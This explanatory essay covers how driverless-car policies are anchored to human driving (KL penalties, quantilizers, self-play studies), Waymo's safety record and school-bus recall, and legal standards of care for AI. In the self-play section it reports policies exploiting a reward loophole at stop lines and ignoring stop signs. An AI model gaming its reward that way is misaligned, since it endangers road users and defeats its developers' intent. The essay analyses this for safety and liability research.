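Suppose that drivers who meet the truck at the T-junction brake in a straight line 70% of the time, brake and steer 29% of the time, and drift 1% of the time, and that the developers' rewards for these manoeuvres are 0, 1 and 3. At *β* = 1 the factors are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which add up to 1.69. The new probability of drifting is 0.20 / 1.69, or about 0.12.

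| Manoeuvre | Reward | Human drivers | *β* = 2 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Brake and steer | 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Drift | 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

Halving *β* from 1 to 0.5 makes the drift about five times as likely. Doubling every reward while leaving *β* alone would have the same effect, so interpreting *β* requires knowing the scale of the rewards. The same exponential also applies to mistakes in the rewards. If drifting earns 3 only because the developers forgot about cyclists, a low *β* makes a manoeuvre that is rare among human drivers the car's usual response.

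The formula cannot produce a manoeuvre that has zero probability under the human reference policy, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. But an estimated reference policy usually gives every manoeuvre at least a small probability, and a large enough reward can make even a very unlikely one likely.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, proposed a different limit for systems whose goals leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer ranks human-like actions by reward, keeps only the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how often people choose it.

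With *q* = 0.1, the best tenth of responses to the truck consists of all the drifts (0.01) and some of the steering (0.09). Dividing these by 0.1 gives a 10% chance of drifting and a 90% chance of steering. With *q* = 0.01, the car always drifts.

Dividing by *q* can raise the probability of an action to at most 1/*q* times the human figure, and this limits the harm the car can do. If *h*(*a*) is the harm from an action, including any harm that the reward ignores, then

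expected harm = Σ *π*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ Σ [human(*a*) / *q*] *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected human harm

Suppose that three drifts in ten hit a cyclist, that the other manoeuvres never do, and that the developers don't know this. Human drivers would then hit a cyclist in 0.3% of these encounters. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so in 3%, or ten times the human rate, which is the most it can reach however wrong the rewards are. With the KL penalty at *β* = 0.5, the figure would depend on the rewards, and here it would be about 18%, or 59 times the human rate.

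The proof assumes that harm can't be negative, so a benefit in one case does not cancel an injury in another. The model of human behaviour must also be accurate, because the bound is relative to the model and not to real drivers. Finally, the proof assumes that an action does the same harm whether a person or a machine performs it, but edging into a junction, for example, may be riskier for a machine.

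The bound is useful only if the human level of hidden harm is low, because ten times an ordinary crash rate would be intolerable. The essay *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect a low level: people who write a reward may forget some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Developers of driverless cars, for example, will surely penalise rear-end collisions but are more likely to overlook a kind of accident that human drivers almost never cause.

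Finally, the proof covers only a single choice. If a car makes many choices and quantilizes separately at each one, the limits multiply together. Ten choices with *q* = 0.5 could make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is among people. Developers can avoid this by applying *q* once to a whole manoeuvre, but then they need a good model of how often people perform each manoeuvre, including rare ones.

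### Adding rewards to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, was an early demonstration of what rewards can add to imitation. The study used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss. The reward only penalised driving within a metre of another road user or the road's edge, and the car learned the rest of its behaviour by imitation. The table gives results for systems trained on the most dangerous tenth of the segments, counting a collision or a departure from the road as a failure.

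| Training | Failures, most dangerous 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best imitation method | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Combining the two methods cut failures by 38% in the most dangerous segments, where human examples are scarce. Across all segments it did no better than imitation, and the car made less progress. In 15 of 40 failures that the researchers classified, another vehicle hit the car because the car was not where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation. The other vehicles were replaying recordings and could not brake, so the experiment exaggerates this danger.

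Later researchers relied more on self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulator and learn from their interactions. The traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to program the other drivers. But the copies may settle on conventions that differ from human ones. Nothing built into self-play favors one side of the road, and the copies may pass very close to one another because each has learned how the others respond.

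In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested whether penalizing departures from human driving makes learned policies collide less with human drivers. They built a human reference policy from 30 minutes of driving and gave the penalty for departing from it a weight of 0.06. In 10,000 new traffic scenes, policies trained without the penalty collided in 8.9% of cases when driving among copies of themselves, but in 27.3% when the other vehicles replayed human recordings. With the penalty, the collision rate among replayed human drivers fell to 14.7%.

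These two researchers measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from the human policy to the car's, so the exponential formula does not strictly apply. Their version mainly penalises the car for neglecting what people do, and less for adding something unusual. In the truck example, with the same rewards and a weight of 1, it would raise the probability of drifting to 0.62 instead of 0.12. Two makers could therefore truthfully report the same weight and sell cars that behave very differently.

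The newest experiment of this kind used far more computing. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies on 20 billion simulated steps, equal to about 63 years of driving. A policy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The human reference policy again came from as little as 30 minutes of driving, and its weight was 0.075. The researchers tested the results in 10,000 new scenes against replayed human traffic:

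| Training | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human driving data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The remaining collisions were also milder. When training used no human driving, 23.3% of the collisions the car caused changed its speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. The share was 2.0% for the anchored policy in that comparison.

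Policies trained without an anchor to human data squeezed through narrow gaps and finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, against 6.4 seconds with the anchor. The developers had not explicitly rewarded speed, but the training method discounted later rewards, as reinforcement learning usually does, so arriving sooner was worth slightly more. The human data partly corrected for the preference for speed that this discounting had introduced.

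The recordings came from expert drivers of Waymo's vehicles, not from ordinary motorists. A reference policy built from expert driving may be closer to the standard of a careful driver than to customary practice. A maker that says its car stays close to human practice should have to say whose practice it means.

### Driving with no human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a neural network to drive without using any human driving. They simulated 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine, with up to 150 road users sharing each map. The same network controlled every road user, but the researchers varied the weights in their rewards, so that some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a rare few were willing to drive against the traffic. The network could not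 see the other road users' weights, so it had to learn to cope with all of these behaviours.

The resulting policy beat the previous best systems on three independent tests, including tests based on real traffic. In one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five of them. In its own simulator, it drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For reference, the paper gives the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. That comparison is weak evidence about safety on real roads, because the surrounding vehicles in the simulator were copies of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the car did not have to interpret camera images.

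Some of the behaviour the policy learned would need defending in court. In one test, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape a vehicle accelerating towards it from behind. Few drivers would think of this manoeuvre, which might have needed a legal excuse like the one the New York court accepted in *Tedla v. Ellman*.

Later work suggests that the method is hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to deploy them. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane but fell short of Apple's results. They exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Copies trained together can rely on one another to give way, but human drivers may not give way when the policy depends on it.

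More training alone does not solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that policies trained for up to 100 billion steps in traffic made up of copies of themselves did not transfer reliably to traffic that followed a different driving model. The paper describes Apple's varied rewards as a convincing remedy, so diversity in training may partly replace human data.

Developers disagree about whether to anchor driving policies to human behaviour at all. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises human anchors for tying a policy to recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore. *SHRED* (2026) describes training simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without any recorded human movements. The truck automation company Plus says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it also uses self-play to prepare its trucks for rare and dangerous encounters.

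### Robots that practise on real tasks

Amin and colleagues applied a similar idea to robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The system learned first from human demonstrations and then from practice on real machines. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network estimated how much each action had helped. During training, the system labelled actions with estimates above a threshold as good, and the robot was later instructed to produce good actions when in use.

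This is close to a quantilizer. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a natural way to build one is to sample from a model of behaviour, conditional on the result being good. The threshold for a good result plays the role of *q*.

On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It could also remove a particular fault. A robot that had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

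The reference policy in this method mixes human demonstrations with attempts by earlier versions of the robot, so a policy can stay close to its reference and still move steadily away from human practice. If each round used only the previous round's attempts and kept the best half, three rounds could make an action eight times as likely as it was among the original demonstrators. The company's method moves more slowly because it keeps the demonstrations in the data. The limit on each round would matter less to a court than how far the policy had moved in total from the human demonstrations.

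### The cost of surprising other people

Unusual driving can be safer for the car and still cause accidents around it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a policy trained on rewards alone slowed down in the middle of a junction and the vehicle behind ran into it. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, warns that policies that maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

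The experiments support the warning only indirectly, because no person was driving in any of them. Replayed traffic follows its recorded path whatever the car does, while a real driver would often brake or move over. Cornelisse and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing their policies against simple programmed drivers that keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The benefit of driving like a person was smaller when others could respond. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the 30-minute anchor reduced the collisions the car caused from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among the programmed drivers.

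Neither test measures the harm that a startled driver might do to someone else, for example by swerving into a cyclist. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only driving on real roads can truly establish whether a policy is compatible with human drivers. They suggest virtual-reality tests with people as a partial substitute.

Predictability also matters more in some situations than in others. When traffic merges, everyone depends on predicting the others, and an unusual maneuver saves a second or two at most. When a truck blocks the road, the usual response may fail, and an unusual one may be worth the risk. A maker could therefore keep the car close to human practice in ordinary traffic and give it more freedom in emergencies. The Waymo method does something like this without a separate switch, because imitation dominates where human examples are common and the reward dominates where they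 are rare.

### *β* and *q* as evidence

For a court, *β* and *q* are more informative than most facts about a neural network, because someone at the company chose them before the accident. Where the rules forbid a car to learn while in use, as the UN's do, they also stay the same after the sale. An expert could ask what values the developers tried, what happened at each, and why they settled on one. After a death, having used the same value in an earlier project would be a poor reason. Lu and colleagues tested a range of weights and found that a balance between imitation and reward worked best, but they acknowledge that choosing the trade-off still takes rules of thumb.

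The value of *β* alone would prove little, because the expert would also need the scale of the rewards, the direction of the divergence and the source of the human data. The letter itself can mislead, since in a later formula by Amin and colleagues a larger *β* moves the robot further from its reference policy. Apple's network also has settings that a maker can change without retraining. Lowering its sensitivity to red lights makes it more likely to run them, and a court would want to know who could change that setting.

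Under the reasonable-alternative test for design defects, each other value of *β* is a possible alternative design. It needs no new parts, and trying it may take little computing. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, so they could have compared five values in about three days. A production car needs much more computing and testing, but a firm that has trained its system once can usually train it again with a different *β*.

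The cyclist hit by the drifting car would argue that *β* was too low. If the maker used a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, the cyclist could add that the maker had accepted up to 100 times the human level of any harm missing from the reward. The maker would have to show that it had tested for such harm, or that the human level was extremely low.

### Held too close to human practice

The passenger who was hurt when the car only braked could argue the opposite, that the maker had kept the car's driving too close to that of human drivers. This argument resembles the one in *The T.J. Hooper*, and the maker's own training runs may show that a better precaution was available.

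Some experiments support the technical part of this claim. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that cars left the road more often as the human anchor grew stronger, because they copied some of the bad actions in the data. In replayed traffic, the off-road rate was 7.0% without the anchor and 9.3% with it. In the 2026 experiment, a poor anchor, built from only ten minutes of driving and given a modest weight, raised the share of scenes with any collision from 2.7% to 3.9%, although the car caused fewer of them.

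The maker's best defence is that a weaker anchor would have injured other people. Suppose that braking in a straight line hurts the passenger in 40% of encounters with the truck, steering in 10% and drifting in 5%, and that 30% of drifts hit a cyclist, as before. With the probabilities from the truck example, 1,000 encounters would produce these injuries:

| | Human drivers | *β* = 2 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 |
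|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers hurt | 310 | 270 | 218 | 101 |
| Cyclists hit | 3 | 11 | 36 | 176 |
| Total | 313 | 281 | 254 | 277 |

On these invented figures, a maker that chose *β* = 2 held the car too close to human practice, since *β* = 1 would have prevented 27 injuries. A maker that chose *β* = 1 could answer a claim that it also stayed too close by showing that a weaker anchor would have caused more injuries in total. At *β* = 0.5 the car would still injure fewer people than human drivers do, but most of the injured would be cyclists, who did not choose to ride in it. Judged only by total injuries, *β* = 0.5 is better than *β* = 2, but a jury might not agree. The maker also has a commercial reason to favour its passengers.

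The passenger would also have to prove that a different setting would have changed the outcome of this accident. At *β* = 1 the car would still have braked in a straight line 41% of the time, and steering would not have saved every passenger, so the odds of a different outcome might be close to even. Proof would be easier if the finished car always took its most probable action instead of choosing at random. It would then brake at *β* = 2, steer at *β* = 1 and drift at *β* = 0.5, and an expert could rerun the accident in a simulator at each setting.

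## Waymo's record: safer on average, yet passing stopped school buses

The injury counts in the truck example are hypothetical, but Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough to provide real ones. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in and around five American cities with nobody at the wheel, and had far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. They had also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which Texas law forbids and careful drivers do not do. Whether Waymo's driving counts as careful therefore depends on whether it is compared with the average human crash rate or with what careful drivers do.

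### How Waymo compares crashes

Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with a human crash rate based on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. The human rate covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

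Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a court that compared a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

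| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided. The other figures are calculated from these with exact Poisson intervals (a standard method for counts of rare events), treating the human rate as known. The result for serious injuries is the least certain because it is based on three crashes, but even the smallest reduction in its interval is large. That count could rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and sometimes has to publish without one.

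The results have changed little as the fleet has grown. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a journal paper covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving motorcyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. With almost five times the mileage, the main types look like this:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
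|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault and do not separate those in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. A car that brakes where other drivers do not expect it to would be hit from behind more often, but these figures can't show whether that happened.

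All of this is Waymo's own analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage and its list of crashes. Its papers on the method have also passed peer review. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

A more serious limitation is that the human rate covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and all passenger cars, including old ones. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's automatic braking hides the faults of its driving computer. In an analysis they cite, early users of an automation feature that needs human supervision had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, although their cars still did much better than the average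 American vehicle.

Waymo says there are no public figures for the miles driven by sober, attentive people, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. That seems unlikely, since other people's mistakes injure careful drivers too. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one per 74 million miles, which implies only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

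### The school bus recall

Waymo designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the release could cause a car waiting for a school bus to treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

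Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought earlier incidents were very likely. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December its safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

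The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, it counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter on 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of these five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. The car then drove through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel to and from school.

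Some of these five cars may not yet have had the correction, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November. Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five non-Waymo cars also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody was hit.

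The software correction addressed the car's error of judging that it was blocking the bus, but it could not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes a summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

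Waymo recalled cars in 2026 for other problems of this kind. They might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA, and they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. On 30 November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeway failures.

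### What the crash figures leave out

The school bus incidents added nothing to Waymo's crash figures because nobody was hurt. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 84% below the human rate. Even if one of the cars had seriously injured a child, the fleet's reduction in serious-injury crashes would have been 93% instead of 95%.

Koopman and Widen had anticipated this problem. They imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They expect the public to reject both results, because people also care about who is hurt and whether the car broke a rule. In their view, causing fewer deaths than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient.

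American regulators already work roughly this way. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design flaw behind a pattern of incidents, and has not historically compared a vehicle's total risk with that of human drivers. They also list robotaxi failures that seldom appear in crash statistics. For example, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, though none was definitely shown to have harmed anyone.

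A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. One driver's misunderstanding of the school bus law affects only that driver's behavior, but a single software release put the same fault in more than 3,000 Waymo cars. Waymo then corrected it in all of them within two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

A fair comparison would measure violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates, but the recall report does not include them. Five other cars also passed the bus in January, so people break this law too, but this doesn't show that most drivers do. Even if most drivers did, custom would be no more of a defence than it is for rolling stops. The excuse from *Tedla v. Ellman* would not apply either, because waiting for a stopped bus puts nobody in greater danger.

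To test the rival comparators, suppose that a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus and injures a child.

### One average for people and machines

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that a comparison with reasonable people would demand too little of AI, because AI should outperform people at many tasks. A comparison with other AI systems is often impossible because there are too few of them. He therefore combines the two groups. An AI system is negligent if it causes injury more often than all the people and machines that do the same kind of thing, taken together. For driving, the limit is

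(human miles × human rate + AI miles × AI rate) / total miles

Suppose people drive 1,000 million miles with 4 injury crashes per million miles, and AI systems drive 100 million miles with 1 per million. The limit is then (4,000 + 100) / 1,100, or 3.73. If human driving falls to 500 million miles and AI driving rises to 600 million, the limit falls to (2,000 + 600) / 1,100, or 2.36. The table shows what happens to a small new system whose rate stays at 3.0.

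| Human miles (millions) | AI miles (millions) | Limit | System at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.73 | Not negligent |
| 500 | 600 | 2.36 | Negligent |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.27 | Negligent |

The system becomes negligent once AI does more than a third of the driving, although its own performance has not changed. Diamantis considers this an advantage, because the law becomes stricter as the technology improves. A maker could reasonably object that when it sells a car, it cannot know what the limit will be five years later. But makers of driverless cars can update their software, so a firm that leaves an outdated system on the road does so by choice. The objection is stronger for a surgical robot whose maker must seek approval for every change.

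Diamantis also says that the rule encourages firms to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall". Whether it does depends on whose driving the new system replaces. In the second row, if the system at 3.0 takes over 100 million miles from people, it prevents 100 injury crashes but still counts as negligent under the rule. If it takes those miles from the better AI systems, it causes 200 more injury crashes. The rule gives the right incentive when a new system replaces a representative mix of existing traffic, but it can discourage a moderately safe system that would mainly replace bad human drivers.

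Waymo easily meets this standard, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human rate of 3.77, and one more injury would not change that. The family of the child by the school bus would lose, because the average over all driving hides the fault. They could argue that the "same type of conduct" is only driving near stopped school buses, but there would then be too little data to judge the fault. By the same Poisson method, a single injury is compatible with a true average of anything from 0.03 to 5.6 injuries over the same driving.

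Diamantis could reply that liability for odd mistakes might keep a safer technology off the road. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, with about six fewer injury crashes a week than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Taking every car off the road until engineers had solved the school bus problem would therefore have led to more injuries. But without stopping altogether, Waymo could have avoided the streets around schools at certain hours, or perhaps gone back to the earlier software, in which this behaviour had not appeared. A court that looks only at the fleet's average safety record has no reason to ask about such precautions.

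Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that statistical baselines can become circular. If nearly all competent doctors use one diagnostic model, its error rate will match the profession's, so the model can never be negligent by comparison. The same could happen on the road, where Waymo would be judged against its own record if it did all the driving. Even if people still drove 10% of all miles and Waymo the rest, at their present rates, the combined limit would be 0.98, close to Waymo's own 0.67.

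Ramakrishnan also objects that it is often unclear which systems belong in the comparison. A general assistant that burns down the house it manages has no obvious group of people or machines to be compared with. He accepts that baselines work better for narrow systems like those that drive cars. But even for cars, a court would have to decide whether to include supervised systems like Tesla's, and whether a new software release starts a new record.

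### One incident at a time

Koopman and Widen treat negligent driving by the computer as a separate problem from total risk. They hold the computer to the ordinary standard of negligence, so jurors would ask what a careful person would have done behind that school bus. That person would have waited, so the company is liable regardless of the fleet's other 271 million miles. A human driver's thirty years without an accident likewise would not excuse running over a child.

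An early lawsuit, *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), took this approach. A motorcyclist sued over a collision with one of the company's self-driving test cars in San Francisco. He alleged ordinary negligence rather than a product defect, claiming that the car itself had driven carelessly by moving into his lane. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent in this sense. But the complaint shows how little new law the approach needs, which is consistent with Dickinson's (2026) argument in *Law Proofing the Future* that long-standing general rules, including those of tort, can usually govern new technology.

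Diamantis's complaint that a human standard is too lenient has some merit, because a car with sensors on every side should notice things a person would miss. But Koopman and Widen use the human driver as a minimum and add other requirements, such as following industry safety standards and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

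Makers have the opposite complaint, that they would pay for every strange mistake and get no credit for the crashes their cars avoid. But nobody sues over a crash that didn't happen. If jurors blamed human drivers for half of their injury crashes, drivers covering Waymo's mileage would lose about 512 claims. Waymo would lose 183 even if jurors blamed it for every crash it was in. Judging each incident separately would therefore cost Waymo more in total than those drivers only if each claim against it cost nearly three times as much. Large awards against technology companies make this possible, but the extra cost would come from how juries set damages, not from the human standard.

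Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that courts should judge the developer's care and not the machine's. He imagines a chatbot that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, because its developer had connected it to a faulty database. The chatbot may have acted reasonably given its data, but the developer should not escape liability for that reason.

The January incident in Austin has the same structure. The car stopped before anyone else did, requested help because its software was uncertain, and relied on the answer. If the software alone counts as the driver, it arguably took care. The useful questions are then how Waymo trained its assistants, what they could see, and why one person's "no" was enough to send a car past an extended stop arm. But Koopman and Widen count the systems that support a vehicle on the road as part of the vehicle. On their view, the car and its assistant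 together drove past the bus, which a careful driver would not have done.

Both approaches would probably make Waymo liable for what happened in January, but they could give different results in other cases. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and the car still drove badly, Ramakrishnan's question would favour the developer, while Koopman and Widen's comparison would favour the person the car injured. The law on human drivers gives some support to the second result, since an employer generally pays for an employee's careless driving even if it chose and trained the employee well.

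### When the machine is the better driver

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott accepts that courts should first compare machines with people. But in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that once AI is safer than people and can practically replace them, it "should set the baseline for the new standard of care". A human driver would then be negligent for causing a crash that a reasonable machine would have avoided.

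Waymo's figures show how demanding Abbott's standard would be. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Many of those drivers would probably have been driving as well as most people can. Abbott's standard would hold them liable for ordinary human limitations, which comes close to strict liability. Abbott could reply that the law already requires a new driver to perform like an experienced one. His standard also applies only where the machine is a practical substitute. Someone in central Phoenix might be able to take a driverless taxi, but a farmer in Montana could not, so the standard would have to vary by place and perhaps by income.

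School buses raise a different difficulty because people handle them better than the car does. If the reasonable machine is the typical robotaxi, and other companies' cars also misjudge school buses, an industry-wide fault would become the standard. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected that reasoning for tugs. Abbott's idea works better when applied to each task separately, with the machine as the standard for crossing intersections and the careful person as the standard for school buses. But a court would then be comparing the car with an imaginary ideal driver who combines the strengths of both.

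Mark Geistfeld, another legal scholar, argues in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), which Ramakrishnan cites, that a fleet is like a single driver with a very long record, because one program drives every car. The fleet's total performance is therefore good evidence of whether the design is reasonably safe. Some crashes will remain, and Geistfeld says the maker should disclose that risk to buyers, for example through the price of insurance. Judging the design by fleet performance gives makers a target they can test against before release, and spares juries from examining millions of lines of software after every crash.

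Disclosure doesn't protect the child by the school bus, who isn't a customer and hasn't agreed to anything. Ramakrishnan similarly criticizes product liability in general for concentrating on consumers when many of the people at risk are bystanders. He notes that makers of ordinary cars already tend to put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'. Geistfeld would have to answer with the fleet's record, which can include bystanders. Waymo's record does include them, and its 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is among its best results.

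A fleet can have a good overall safety record and still have a fault that its maker could easily have fixed. If courts treated fleet performance as strong evidence instead of a complete defence, the family could rebut that evidence by identifying a better design. Waymo wrote and installed its correction less than two months after the first known incident, and there is no sign that it made the cars worse at anything else. Under the Carroll Towing test, the burden of correcting the fault was small and the possible harm was the death of a child.

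### Proof and the choice of rule

A family suing over a self-driving car may not be able to show why its neural network acted as it did. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that this "black-box" problem is less serious than it seems. Negligence and design-defect claims use objective standards, so the family needs to prove what the car did and what it should have done, not how the software reached its decision. A video of the car passing a bus with its stop arm out would provide most of the proof. The recall report explains the fault in the September release, but the family could make its case without it.

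Ramakrishnan would make proof easier still by letting a claimant reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, provided the AI system clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. Product liability law already has a similar "malfunction" rule. A jury might treat the malfunction as decisive and ignore good engineering, although the developer could still present its tests and its reasons. The proposal would change little in the school bus case, because the car broke a safety law. It would matter more where no statute applies, for example if a car stopped for no reason in fast traffic.

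Abraham and Sharkey disagree with Ramakrishnan about whether one rule should cover most AI. Ramakrishnan favours negligence because it is flexible enough to cover products, services and internal decisions. Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence for some applications and product liability, strict liability or special statutes for others. Their approach would let courts use crash statistics for cars without having to invent equivalents for chatbots, but it would also lead to disputes about which rule applies. For example, the September fault looks like a product defect and the wrong answer in January looks like a careless service, although the danger to the children was the same. Abraham and Sharkey could reply that courts already sort such claims when a hospital's equipment and staff both contribute to an injury.

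Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of liability can discourage developers from looking for problems, since what they find may be used as evidence against them. Waymo discovered its first school bus incident through its own monitoring, without being prompted by a citation or complaint. A company that monitored less carefully would have had fewer known violations and the same crash statistics until a child was hurt. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate these risks before anyone is injured.

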